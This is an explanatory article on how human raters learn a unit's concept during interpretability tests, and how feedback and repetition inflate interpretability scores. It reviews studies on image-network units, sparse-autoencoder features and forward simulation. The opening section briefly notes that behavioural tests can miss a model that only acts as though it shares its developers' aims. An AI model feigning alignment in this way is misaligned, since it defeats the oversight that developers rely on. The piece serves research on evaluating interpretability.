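# When human raters learn a model's concepts during evaluation, what does an interpretability score measure?

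## What do people do in a test of interpretability?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does. A neural network is a program made up mostly of numbers, often billions of them, which an automatic training process adjusts until the network does well at some task, such as sorting photographs or continuing a text. Engineers choose the training process but not what the network learns from it, and reading the numbers afterwards tells them very little. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. The survey treats this gap as a safety problem because tests of outward behaviour can miss a model that only acts as though it shared its developers' aims.

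Researchers often split a network into small pieces and find out what each piece responds to. They then test whether people can understand the pieces. In the usual test, people look at examples and predict what a piece will do with new ones. The piece's score is the share of predictions that are correct. People learn as they take the test, which complicates the score.

### Units and their concepts

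Researchers call the pieces units, or features. For Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, a unit can be anything in the network that turns an input into a single number. The simplest case is one artificial neuron. In image networks it is often a channel, which applies the same filter at every position in the picture. It can also be a direction, meaning a weighted mix of many neurons that researchers read off as one number. They often find directions with a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a long list of directions, only a few of them active at a time. (The reason for the detour is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.)

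A unit is easy to measure. You feed in a picture and record the number. A channel gives a grid of numbers, one for each position. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues averaged the grid to get one number per picture. (A CNN is a convolutional neural network, a common type of image network.) They did this for 50,000 photographs and sorted them from those that drive the unit most strongly to those that drive it least.

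The *model's concept* is the set of inputs to which a unit responds strongly. This set may not match any word. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with an invented neuron and six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active for only the first three. The guess "dogs" leaves out the cat, while "animals" wrongly includes the bear, the monkey and the flamingo. Only "pets" sorts all six correctly. Real units seldom fit a word this neatly, and some may respond to sets of inputs that match no human category. An *ontology* is the whole set of categories that a model or a person uses to sort the world, and a model's ontology may differ from ours.

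### Why ask people?

The usual definitions of interpretability refer to a person, although some methods use a computer to compare each unit with a list of labels. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define it as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Their argument for wanting it starts from incompleteness. Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, or write down everything that fairness requires, so people instead inspect the system's reasoning and judge whether it is sound, which they can do only if they can follow it.

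Units are supposed to help by matching ideas people already have. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes the goal as features that "map straightforwardly onto human concepts", which would let people use familiar concepts to turn a topic up or down inside a language model. Whether a unit matches such a concept depends on people as much as on the network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, therefore call human evaluation the gold standard, and accept language models as substitute raters only to the extent that their judgements agree with those of humans.

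Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a test called *forward simulation*, in which a person sees an explanation and an input, then predicts the model's output. This is harder than saying whether the explanation makes sense, because people can easily feel they understand something when they don't. A prediction is correct if it matches what the model does, even if the model is wrong. For example, if a wolf detector is also active for huskies in snow, the correct prediction for a husky in snow is "active".

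Tests built on the same idea give raters (the people who take part) different tasks. Raters may click on the spot in a picture where they expect a unit to be active, as in Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, or grade its expected activity as low, medium or high, as in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026). With text, they may pick the odd passage out of five. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, saw "a serious need for consensus on proper procedure". For units in image networks, though, the *two-alternative forced choice* is common enough to serve as the standard case. Each trial has two options, exactly one of which is correct.

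### One trial, step by step

In an invented example, a unit responds to surfaces full of small, regular holes, but the rater does not know this. The right of her screen shows nine *reference images* that activate the unit strongly, including a colander, a honeycomb, a loudspeaker grille, a crumpet and a drain cover. The left shows nine that hardly activate it, such as a snowfield, a bedsheet and a glass of milk. She sees two *query images* between them that are new to her, a shower head and a dinner plate, and has to choose which one belongs with the images on the right.

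*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used roughly this layout. The rater needs no knowledge of neural networks. Borowski and colleagues told lay raters that some images were the "favorite images" of a "computer program" and asked them to find another.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), an earlier experiment, describes the two steps in such a trial. The rater first identifies what the strong references share, then chooses the query image that shows more of it. Our rater might start with "kitchen things", because of the colander and the crumpet, and drop that idea when she sees the drain cover. She might then try "round things", but the loudspeaker grille is square. Then she notices the holes and picks the shower head.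 She never has to put the concept into words, though in many studies she also marks how confident she is, typically from 1 to 3.

In some studies, the next trial starts as soon as the rater has chosen. In others, she first gets *trial-by-trial feedback*, for instance a green frame around her choice if it was correct and a red one if it was not. This feedback changes what she can know about the model's concept. Suppose another rater stuck with "kitchen things" and chose the plate. Without feedback, he can keep that idea for the whole session. With feedback, he learns immediately that the plate was wrong and the shower head was right, which gives him another labelled example of the concept and corrects his mistake.

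### From answers to a score

Some trials in a session do not count toward the score. *Practice trials* come first and let raters get used to the task, usually with feedback. Borowski and colleagues used practice units that did not appear later, so that raters could not learn a tested unit in advance. *Catch trials* are mixed in with the real ones and have an obvious answer. For example, one query image may be an exact copy of a reference image or, as in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026), one of two groups of pictures may be identical to the group that raters have to match. Raters who fail these trials have probably stopped paying attention, and researchers can discard their data.

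The rest is simple arithmetic. The *interpretability score* is the number of correct answers divided by the number of answers, for one unit or averaged over many units of a model. With two options, pure guessing gives 50% in the long run, so the useful range runs from 50% to 100%. (In the five-passage version for text, guessing gives 20%.)

Scores from guessing vary widely when there are few trials. If a rater guesses on *n* independent trials, the standard deviation of the score is √(0.25/*n*). For 40 trials that is about 8 percentage points, so a rater who is guessing could easily score anywhere from 34% to 66%. For a single unit with 30 answers, the range is about 32% to 68%. A score of 90% is far outside either range, so a rater who reaches it is clearly not guessing.

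But the score is an average, so it doesn't reflect the order of the answers. Nine correct answers out of ten give the same score whether the mistake came first, last or in the middle. The order matters if raters change during the session, and they can change in more than one way.

### What raters can learn

*Inferring the concept within a trial* is the learning that the format requires. Even a rater who is already familiar with holes has to work out from the references that holes are what matters this time. She can do this in seconds, without feedback, the first time she encounters the unit. How well she does depends on the references and on the categories she already has. If "surface with regular holes" is easy for her to see, nine pictures are enough.

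*Learning one unit's concept over repeated trials* needs the same unit to come back. Feedback speeds this up, since every answer corrects or confirms a hunch, but it is not strictly necessary. If each trial brings nine fresh strong references, then after five trials the rater has seen 45 examples, and she may find a pattern that no single set made plain. Paulo and Belrose point out that this separates human raters from language models. A language model can start every trial with a blank slate, whereas a person carries information from one set of examples to the next. They shuffled the units to weaken the effect. (If the same query images return as well, a rater may simply remember the answer, which requires no concept at all.)

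*Learning general strategies for the task* helps with every unit, including units the rater has never seen. She might learn to check colour first, or to rely on small details more than the main object. Elimination is a powerful strategy. The dinner plate in our example is smooth and pale, like the snowfield and the bedsheet, so a rater can reject it and choose the shower head without thinking about holes. To measure the effect of such shortcuts, Colin and colleagues replaced the strong references with pictures that carried little or no information about the unit. Raters still scored 60.0% for one model and 53.6% for another, instead of the expected 50%. In the 2021 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, raters compared two copies of a photograph with different parts covered, and the best simple rules of thumb reached about 63% without any references.

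Those figures show that the strategies exist and work, but the evidence that people learn them is weaker. Lay raters told Borowski and colleagues that feedback had helped them learn new strategies. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), a user study of explanations for an automated system, errors fell by about 11% from practice to test even in the group that received no explanations. Some of that drop may come from learning about the particular system rather than the task in general, so it is probably best to read it as a sign that people improve with practice, without assuming what they learned.

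In principle, switching to a new unit can separate learning a concept from learning a general strategy. A rater who improved by learning that one unit responds to holes should lose that gain on a unit that responds to fur, while a gain from a better general strategy should remain. Skill at inference within a trial should show from the first trial with either unit. In practice, a rater may well be doing all three at once, and a single percentage combines their effects.

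### Two raters at 90%

Suppose an image network has a unit that responds to wading birds. Two raters each complete 20 training trials on this unit with feedback, then 20 trials on new pictures without feedback (a *transfer test*). The strong references all show birds at the water's edge, and so do many of the query images, whether the unit responds to them strongly or weakly.

One rater is a birdwatcher. She sees curlews, redshanks and avocets, thinks "waders", and immediately chooses a godwit over a gull. She gets 18 of the 20 training trials and 18 of the 20 test trials right, missing the others because of a few blurred photographs. The other rater has never paid attention to birds. He notices the mud and water and settles on "shoreline", which doesn't help him choose when both query images show a shoreline. He gets 11 of the 20 training trials right, most of them towards the end, as the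 green frames repeatedly mark birds with long legs and long thin bills. By the test he has learned the concept, and he also gets 18 of the 20 trials right.

| | Training, with feedback | Test, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Birdwatcher | 18 of 20 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Newcomer | 11 of 20 (55%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |

A study that reports only the test gives both of them 90%. Pooling all 40 trials would separate them, but it would give the newcomer 72.5%. That score suggests he half understood the unit throughout, which isn't a good description of him at any stage.

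His progress is plausible. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a forward simulation study that also had 20 training trials with feedback and 20 test trials without it. As a group, raters who received fully correct explanations were reliably above chance by the seventh training trial.

The birdwatcher arrived with a category that fits the unit. Doshi-Velez and Kim would say that her expertise had given her the right "cognitive chunks", the groups into which people organise separate pieces of information. For people like her, "wader" is a *natural concept*, one they apply correctly to new cases with little or no training. For people like the newcomer, it may be a *merely learnable concept*, one they apply correctly only after training. Both can now predict the unit equally well on new pictures, which is enough for someone who cares only about prediction, but someone who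 wants to know whether the network sorts birds as people already do also needs the first column of the table. When a unit scores 90%, how much of that score reflects concepts the raters already had, and how much reflects concepts they learned from the model during the test? Should the difference affect whether anyone calls the unit interpretable?

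## Where do published tests let raters learn?

What raters can learn during a test depends mostly on whether they get feedback and how often they see the same unit, and published tests vary in both. In the best-known tests of image networks, a rater sees each unit only one to three times, so learning concepts over repeated trials probably contributed little to the high scores. General strategies may have contributed more. Newer tests of language model features give raters more chance to learn concepts, because a few raters see each feature ten times or more. None of these studies randomly assigned which raters got feedback, so none measured how much feedback raises a score.

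### Feedback after every answer

Borowski and colleagues wanted to see the best performance people could reach, so they showed the rater after every trial which image had been correct. They tested Inception V1, an image classifier from the mid-2010s also called GoogLeNet. In their first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 units under three conditions: with photographs as references, with synthetic images as references, and with no references, only the two query images. A program makes a synthetic image by changing it step by step until the unit responds very strongly. Every rater completed all three conditions and so judged each unit three times, with different query images each time.

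Raters chose correctly in 92% of trials with reference photographs and 82% of trials with synthetic reference images. Without references, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The raters stayed close to chance without references, so the feedback can have taught them little about what this network's units tend to respond to. If they had learned that the units often respond to dogs' faces and wheels, for example, they could have chosen the query image with a face or a wheel in it. Simple rules such as "choose the busier picture" would also have worked without references, so the raters can have learned little of that kind either. Most of the 42 points between guessing and 92% must come from the references on the screen.

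However, the near-chance scores don't rule out that seeing a unit in one block of trials helped raters when that unit came back with references in another. Without references, a rater can't tell which unit a trial is about. If she had learned that one unit responds to wheel spokes, she could not use this until she saw references for that unit.

The published error margins suggest that this carry-over was small. Half the raters saw the synthetic images before the photographs, and the other half saw them after. If the first block had helped a lot with the second, the five raters who got the photographs second would have done much better with them than the five who got them first, and the ten scores would be far apart. They were actually close together. The margin for photographs was 2 points, which stands for two standard errors, so the standard deviation across the ten raters was only about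 3 points. Carry-over between these blocks can then have added about 3 points to the average at most. The same calculation for synthetic images, with a margin of 4 points, allows about 6. (This is a rough bound. It ignores luck in which raters got which order, and it doesn't cover learning that helped both halves equally.)

At the end of the session, Borowski and colleagues also had each rater repeat 18 earlier trials exactly, six from each condition. Scores rose most in the trials without references, rose a little with photographs, and fell slightly with synthetic images. Many raters said afterwards that they remembered these trials, which would explain the pattern. Without references, raters have almost nothing to work the answer out from, so those who do better the second time have probably remembered which image got the green frame. They can do that without learning a concept. Each condition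 also had only 60 repeated answers, and chance alone moves a score based on 60 guesses by about 6 points.

In interviews, most raters said they had changed their strategy during the experiment. The lay raters, who took part only in a second experiment, attributed the change to the feedback. The strategies raters described were to look at colours, edges, repeated patterns or small objects. They seem to have learned the task rather than any unit's concept.

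A separate set of ratings suggests that the effect was modest. Before and after the second experiment, raters judged how well the synthetic images for three units matched photographs that activate the same units. None of the three appeared in the main trials. Each rater completed 160 trials with feedback between the two sets of ratings, but the ratings improved significantly for only one unit. This is weak evidence because the ratings are opinions rather than predictions.

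The article gives averages for whole conditions, but the data from these experiments are public and might settle part of the question. In the first experiment, trials without references came both before and after the blocks with references. If the files record the order of trials, anyone can compare raters' performance on the early and late trials without references. Any improvement would show how much the roughly 90 trials with references and feedback had taught raters that they could still use once the references were gone.

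Zimmermann and colleagues kept the feedback in their 2023 study but removed the repetition. More than 1,900 crowd workers each completed 40 real trials, and no unit appeared twice in a session. Feedback comes too late to help with a unit that never returns, so it can only teach the rater how to do the task. (It may help slightly with related units, since a network can have several that respond to similar things.)

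In the 2023 study, crowd workers with photographs as references scored about 80% on each of nine networks. One was GoogLeNet, on which experts had reached 92% in the laboratory. Both groups got feedback on every trial, so feedback alone is not enough to produce scores above 90%. The 12-point gap shouldn't be attributed to the missing repetition, because the units, photographs and raters also differed.

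Zimmermann and colleagues also barred workers from taking part twice, to avoid "biases introduced through learning effects". Technical problems still let some of them back in. The researchers excluded the extra answers from their analysis and recruited replacements, but they kept the answers in the public dataset, which contains 10,570 that they rejected for this reason alone, or about 260 sessions' worth.

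This is an accidental experiment on learning that the 2023 article does not analyse. If the dataset links each worker's sessions, other researchers could check whether people did better the second time. Improvement on new units would suggest that workers had learned general strategies, while a larger improvement on units they had already seen would suggest that they had learned concepts. If the files keep the order of trials, researchers could also compare the accepted answers from the first ten and last ten trials of a session. With 1,900 raters, each set would contain about 19,000 answers, which is enough to detect a change of one percentage point.

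### Feedback only in practice

Experimenters can prevent raters from learning from feedback during the main trials by ending feedback before them. Zimmermann and colleagues did this in their 2021 experiment, in which raters saw two partly covered copies of a photograph and chose the one that activated a given unit more. Each crowd worker completed 18 main trials, each on a different unit, without feedback. Raters scored 66% to 68% with reference images of any kind and 60% without them.

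Raters received feedback only in the practice trials, which were easy and came in blocks of four. They had to keep practicing on new blocks until they got all four trials in a block correct. The researchers excluded anyone who needed more than five attempts.

This rule trains raters and also selects them, removing many weak raters and keeping nearly all the strong ones. Someone who guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of passing a block, and so a 28% chance of passing at least one of five blocks. That chance rises to 63% for someone who gets 65% of practice trials right, and to 93% for someone who gets 80% right.

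Those figures are correct only if nobody improved during practice, and people probably did. The practice trials came from a pool of only ten. If each block was a fresh random draw, a rater who reached the fifth block had already seen the answers to almost nine of the ten on average, and could pass by remembering them. Some of the people who passed found the task easy from the start, some learned it quickly, some had a good memory and a few were lucky. They had also received anywhere from 4 to 20 training trials with feedback, and the final score doesn't reflect any of these differences.

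The selection complicates one comparison in particular. Raters in the condition without references did not have to get a perfect block, because their practice trials had no obvious right answer. So the gap between 60% and about 67% compares people who passed this filter with people who never faced it. Some of the gap may come from who was left rather than from the reference images. (Other checks, such as catch trials, applied to everyone.)

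Whether a concept is natural depends on the population, which these filters change. The 2023 study had strict checks too. Workers had to get every practice trial right within two or three attempts (the article gives both figures) and answer at least four of five catch trials correctly. Not counting repeat participants, the researchers rejected about 35% of the answers they collected. Many of those surely came from people who weren't paying attention, but attentive people who learn slowly can fail the same checks, and then the score describes quick learners.

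In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test of MACO, their method for making synthetic images. MACO adjusts the positions of the wave patterns that make up an image but keeps their strengths at the average for natural photographs, which makes the results look less noisy. Raters again compared partly covered copies of a photograph. They got feedback in six practice trials and none in the 57 main trials.

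With MACO images as references, the odds of a correct answer were 2 to 2.5 times as high as with no references. An older kind of synthetic image gave no significant advantage. Raters had little to learn about the concepts themselves, because every unit stood for one of the network's output classes, such as peacock, broccoli or cowboy boot, and they already had concepts for such things.

Repetition could still have helped raters. Each of the 19 classes came up three times, once per network. A rater who recognised a peacock in a clear image from one network may have found it easier to recognise in an unclear image from another, which would narrow the differences between the networks. Fel and colleagues randomised the order of the trials, which spreads this help evenly across the networks but doesn't remove it.

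In their pilot study, 42 people tried a version in which one of the two covering squares often landed on the background. Raters without any references got 83% right, presumably by using a general strategy of choosing the copy in which the main object was still visible. The researchers then moved the squares to make the task harder. If they hadn't tested a group without references, 83% would have looked like a very good interpretability score.

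Leaving out feedback also has a drawback. Of the 191 people in the main study, 17 scored significantly below chance. Even if all 191 had been guessing, only about nine or ten should have done that badly, so some of the 17 had probably misread the question or settled on a rule that was backwards. Feedback would have shown them their mistake within a few trials. Without it, Fel and colleagues could only exclude all 17, which raises the average in a different way.

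### Repetition without feedback

People can learn a concept without anyone telling them whether they are right. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, took precautions against this in one of their two tests. They studied networks that learn from photographs without labels, and the clusters of images that these networks treat as similar. A cluster is a model's concept, just like the set of images that activates a unit. They called their score "semantic coherence" or learnability, and defined it as

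*C*(*X*) = E[ *i* = *h*(*R*, *x*ᵢ, *x*₁₋ᵢ) ]

Here *X* is the cluster and *R* is a set of ten reference images drawn at random from it. The two query images are *x*₀, another member of the cluster, and *x*₁, an image from outside it. A coin flip sets *i* to 0 or 1, which decides the order the rater sees them in. The rater's answer, *h*, is a guess at *i*, meaning which position holds the member of the cluster. E is the average over all these random choices, including the choice of rater, so *C* is the share of correct answers in a two-alternative forced choice.

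The outside image *x*₁ can be easy or hard to reject. In the easy version, Laina and colleagues drew it at random from all the images outside the cluster. In the hard version, they drew it from the most similar other cluster. To find that cluster, they took a numerical description *f*(*x*) of every image and averaged it over each cluster:

α(*X*) = (1/|*X*|) Σ *f*(*x*)

The most similar cluster is the one whose average α lies closest to that of *X*.

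They tested clusters from two training methods, SeLa and MoCo, and sorted them by purity. Purity is 1 if all the images in a cluster share one label from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, and it falls towards 0 as the labels become more mixed. The scores for three of the seven purity groups were:

| Purity | SeLa, random | SeLa, similar cluster | MoCo, random | MoCo, similar cluster |
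|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 71.8% | 55.3% | 89.8% | 56.8% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 97.2% | 71.8% | 96.5% | 62.5% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 98.8% | 72.2% | 99.2% | 74.8% |

For comparison, raters scored 99.0% on a selection of ImageNet's own categories with random outside images.

The clusters in the middle row don't match any single ImageNet label, but people could sort them almost perfectly after seeing ten examples. One cluster of middling purity showed babies, for which ImageNet has no label, and its most common label was "bassinet". "Baby" is a natural concept, so the name "learnability" is a little misleading here. It refers to what a rater can work out from ten examples within one trial, whereas a concept that is learnable but not natural takes training.

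Many of the low scores in the hard version can be explained by similarity between clusters rather than by flaws in them. Both methods produced 3,000 clusters, three times the number of ImageNet labels, so the most similar cluster often showed the same kind of thing. SeLa, for instance, had separate clusters for close-up portraits of snow leopards and for pictures of the whole animal. Raters might learn such distinctions with practice, but the study did not train them.

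In a second test, Laina and colleagues replaced the ten references with a short description of the cluster, to see whether words alone were enough. They allowed each worker only one task per cluster per day, so that nobody could "unintentionally learn the class from the answers". The study mentions no feedback, but workers could still learn from the query images, because every pair contains one member of the cluster and one outsider. If five pairs in a row each include a snow leopard and the other pictures have nothing in common, a worker will soon know to choose the snow leopard, even if the description is vague.

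The study states this limit only for the test with descriptions. The test with reference images had 20 tasks per cluster, and a worker who did several of them would have seen ten reference images each time. This repeated exposure can hardly matter for most clusters, because scores with random outside images were already close to 100%. It could matter for the muddled clusters in the top row of the table and for the hard version.

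The muddled clusters also show that a low score doesn't always mean people lack the concept. In the lowest purity group for SeLa, raters scored 71.8% with ten examples but 84.2% with a human-written description. Some of these clusters contained blurred or grainy photographs. People know what a bad photograph is, but when they look at ten of them they tend to search for a shared subject. A rater who notices the poor quality after several trials has learned which familiar concept the trials are about. That is much easier than learning a new concept, but both would raise the score in the same way.

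Raters saw the same feature most often in Paulo and Belrose's human test of sparse-autoencoder features. The two researchers were the raters. For each of 56 features of a small language model, they tried to pick the odd passage out of five, and they usually saw each feature 10 to 20 times. Their description of the procedure mentions no feedback. They averaged 65% correct, compared with 20% for guessing, and 78% on passages that activate the feature most strongly.

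Each trial contains four passages that activate the feature, so after 10 to 20 trials a rater has read 40 to 80 of them. Shuffling the features makes learning harder, but a rater can still recognise a feature she saw a few minutes ago, particularly if it responds to something odd.

The researchers also gave the same task to a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5. The human scores were mostly higher. Paulo and Belrose take this as good news, since it suggests that the language model is not using convoluted patterns that people can't see. Learning could explain at least some of the difference, because the humans could build on earlier trials and the language model could not. It is hard to tell from averages over all trials. (*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, a protein study from 2026, appears to use only an automated judge for the same kind of test, as *Towards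 Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it.)

There is some evidence that learning did not distort the results badly. On a smaller set of 40 features, two people each saw only three to five trials per feature, and their scores had a correlation of 0.87. They had little time to learn from so few trials, yet they largely agreed on which features were easy. Learning may still have raised the scores overall while leaving the order of the features much the same. That would matter for estimating what share of features people can understand, but much less for comparing two features.

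Units were repeated even more in the 2021 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues. Its two first authors answered every trial, with ten sets of images per unit under each of five conditions, so each of them saw every unit 50 times, apparently without feedback. They scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers, who saw each unit once. Some of that difference may be due to their expertise and to having designed the task, rather than to repetition. On a difficult task, then, seeing the same units repeatedly does not seem to help much without feedback.

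### How large is the effect?

The table shows how differently the studies handled feedback and repetition. Guessing gives 50% in all of them except the last, where it gives 20%.

| Study | Feedback | Times a rater met the same concept | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | Every trial | 3, plus some repeated trials | 92% with photographs, 82% with synthetic images |
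| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021 | Practice only | 1 | 66% to 68% with references |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023 | Every trial | 1 | About 80% with photographs |
| Fel and colleagues | Practice only | 3, once per network | Odds 2 to 2.5 times those without references |
| Laina and colleagues, reference images | None mentioned | Possibly up to 20 | 72% to 100% with random outside images |
| Paulo and Belrose | None mentioned | Usually 10 to 20 | 65% |

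Comparing the rows does not show the effect of feedback, because they differ in too many other ways. For example, the 2021 task with covered photographs is much harder than choosing between two different photographs, and would give lower scores under any feedback rule.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a replication from 2021. Before their main experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated Borowski and colleagues' test online, with the same network and a subset of the same units. Scores fell from 92% to 84% with photographs and from 82% to 65% with synthetic images.

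Almost everything about the procedure had changed. The raters were 260 crowd workers instead of ten experts in a darkened laboratory, and each completed nine main trials instead of 135. Each rater saw either photographs or synthetic images, so none saw the same unit again in another condition. The article doesn't say whether the main trials gave feedback. Less practice, less careful raters, or a harder selection of units could each have lowered the scores.

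Carry-over between conditions can't account for much of the fall. Within the original experiment's error margins, it could have added up to about 3 points for photographs and 6 for synthetic images, but the scores fell by 8 and 17. The second experiment by Borowski and colleagues, run in the same laboratory with feedback after every trial, is another reason for caution. Raters who saw the same layout of references scored 91% with photographs but only 72% with synthetic images, so the score for synthetic images had already dropped by ten points with no change in the feedback rule.

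To measure the inflation properly, a study would give all raters the same units and images and randomly choose who gets feedback. None of these studies did that, so the size of the inflation remains unmeasured. It probably varies between tests, since raters who start at 92% can gain at most 8 points from learning.

Learning has far more room to raise scores when the query images are less extreme. In most of these tests, the correct image is one of the strongest activators in the whole collection. The 2023 study also tried images from the 99th percentile of a unit's responses, which still activate it more than 99% of other images do. Scores dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell almost to chance with synthetic ones. Raters had apparently understood the images that activate a unit most strongly without understanding much of its other behaviour. Each rater saw each unit only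 once. If they had seen each one 20 times with feedback, their scores might have risen a lot, or hardly at all if the units respond to something people can't pick up.

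## How much can people learn about a model from feedback alone?

People can learn a lot about a model just by seeing what it does. In a 2017 experiment, people guessed a model's exact answer 51% of the time after 50 trials with feedback, compared with 21% for people who got no feedback. Adding explanations did not improve their accuracy. Most later studies also found that people learn a good deal from examples and that explanations often add little. Most of these studies concern a whole model's output rather than single units, and several include a comparison group that got no feedback or no explanations.

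### Fifty trials with feedback

In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) trained crowd workers to predict the behaviour of a program that answers questions about photographs. The program chooses from a fixed list of 1,000 answers and got 62% of the questions right on a standard test. It also behaved in ways a newcomer wouldn't expect. For example, when asked the colour of the grass in a picture with no grass, it tended to name one of the picture's main colours.

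Each person worked with a single question, such as "What time is it?", across 100 photographs. Some people guessed whether the program would answer correctly. Others guessed its exact answer and saw randomly chosen photographs, many of them unrelated to the question. In each task, half the people got feedback after each of the first 50 guesses, along with a running score. Nobody got feedback on the last 50, which served as the test.

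| | Will the program be right? | What exactly will it answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common outcome | 58% | 13% |
| Always giving the program's favourite answer to that question | | 31% |
| People without feedback | 63% | 21% |
| People trained with feedback | 76% | 51% |

The people without feedback went through the same 100 photographs, so they had just as much practice with the task. The 30-point gap in the last column therefore comes from the feedback, or perhaps partly from the motivation of seeing a running score. The article gives 28 people for the whole comparison, but its design and its total of 415 participants both require 56, which makes 14 per group. With groups this small, the true gap could be quite a bit larger or smaller than 30 points, but it is unlikely to be due to chance.

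Some of what people learned was which answers the program gives most often. For a question about the time, a newcomer might predict "3 o'clock", while the program usually answers "daytime". Knowing the most common answer to each question is enough to score 31%, so it could account for about ten of the 30 points they gained. To get from 31% to 51%, people had to learn which photographs lead to which answers. They noticed, for instance, that the program can't count people precisely and bases its number on the general layout of the scene. In informal trials, people did about as well when they moved on to another program of the same kind, which suggests that some of what they learned applies to such programs in general.

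Chandrasekaran and colleagues also trained people on montages of 4 to 16 photographs that had all received the same answer. These people guessed 69% of the answers correctly during training, compared with 49% for people who saw one photograph at a time. But when tested on single photographs, the montage group scored only 42%, while the other group scored 51%. The montage group had apparently learned to spot what several pictures have in common, which was little help with one picture. A montage looks a lot like the reference images in a single-unit test, so a rater who does well with nine references on the screen may know less about the unit than her score suggests.

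Other groups got feedback plus one of three explanations. One was a bar chart of the program's confidence in its top five answers, without the answers themselves. The other two were heat maps of the parts of the photograph that had influenced the answer. None of the three groups did significantly better than people with feedback alone, and some did slightly worse. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there. (With 14 people per group, they could have missed a modest benefit. They also had no group with explanations but no feedback, so explanations might still help people who can't get feedback.)

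### Before and after an explanation

Hase and Bansal wanted to separate what people learn from examples from what they learn from explanations, so in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) they tested the same people before and after showing them explanations. People first studied 16 examples, each with the correct label and the model's prediction, and then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. Afterward, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the model's output for the same new inputs again.

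The participants were 32 undergraduates, some of whom took part twice. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Hase and Bansal chose the inputs so that each model was wrong on half of them. A person who ignored the model and gave the true answer would score 50%.

In the first round, before seeing any explanations, people scored about 70%, which came from the 16 examples and what they already expected of such a model. Five kinds of explanation then changed the average score by between −2.6 and +5.7 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

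Explanations did better in two other comparisons. LIME, which lists the features that mattered most for a prediction and gives each a weight, raised scores on the income model by 11 points. That figure is an average over this test and a second one, in which people predicted how the model would respond to an edited input. On the second test, showing people the most similar known case raised scores by 9.5 points. But these are two significant results out of 20 comparisons, and chance would produce about one.

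Hase and Bansal write that any improvement is "attributable only to the addition of explanations". That goes too far, because people also got a second look at the examples and a second try at the same questions. A group that repeated everything without explanations would have shown how much this was worth, but there was no such group. The other methods give a rough idea. On the income model, the four methods besides LIME gained between 0.3 and 5.3 points, or about 3 on average. If those four explanations were useless, the second try was worth about 3 points, and LIME added the other 8. (Each of these gains has a margin of error of about 9 or 10 points, so this is only a guess.)

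The missing group matters less for the explanations that didn't seem to work. If a second try has any effect, it should raise scores, unless people are getting tired. An explanation that made no difference even with this advantage probably wasn't much use.

### Examples against concepts

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) directly compared examples with explanations in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*. They invented two animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training pictures, colour and block shape also hinted at which animal was shown, and the network learned to use both. Background and posture were irrelevant. Because the animals were invented, nobody could rely on existing knowledge of them.

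One study randomly assigned 240 people to three groups to learn about a network that classified pictures as Peekies or Stretchies. The first group saw only examples, 50 pictures in five columns that ran from those the network was very certain were Peekies to those it was very certain were Stretchies. The second saw counterfactuals, in which a picture changes gradually until the network changes its answer. The third saw concepts that an algorithm had extracted from the network, each shown as a row of pictures with the relevant regions highlighted. Everyone then judged whether each of five attributes mattered to the network, so someone guessing would be right 50% of the time on average.

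| Attribute | Examples only | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (matters) | 86% | 100% | 46% |
| Colour (matters) | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Block shape (matters) | 93% | 90% | 32% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 96% | 79% | 19% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70% | 71% | 32% |
| All five | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

The concepts misled people. If they had only been uninformative, the scores in the last column would be close to 50%. Participants expected the highlighting to mark the attribute that mattered, such as the legs, but it often covered the whole animal and some of the background. Earlier studies of such concepts had only asked people to assign images to them, a task Sixt and colleagues consider too simple to show any insight into the model. The same concern applies to single units, because a rater may choose the right query image every time without knowing what the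 unit contributes to the network's decisions.

Counterfactuals did about as well as plain examples overall. They made the colour hint much easier to find, but they also changed the background slightly, so some people concluded that the background mattered.

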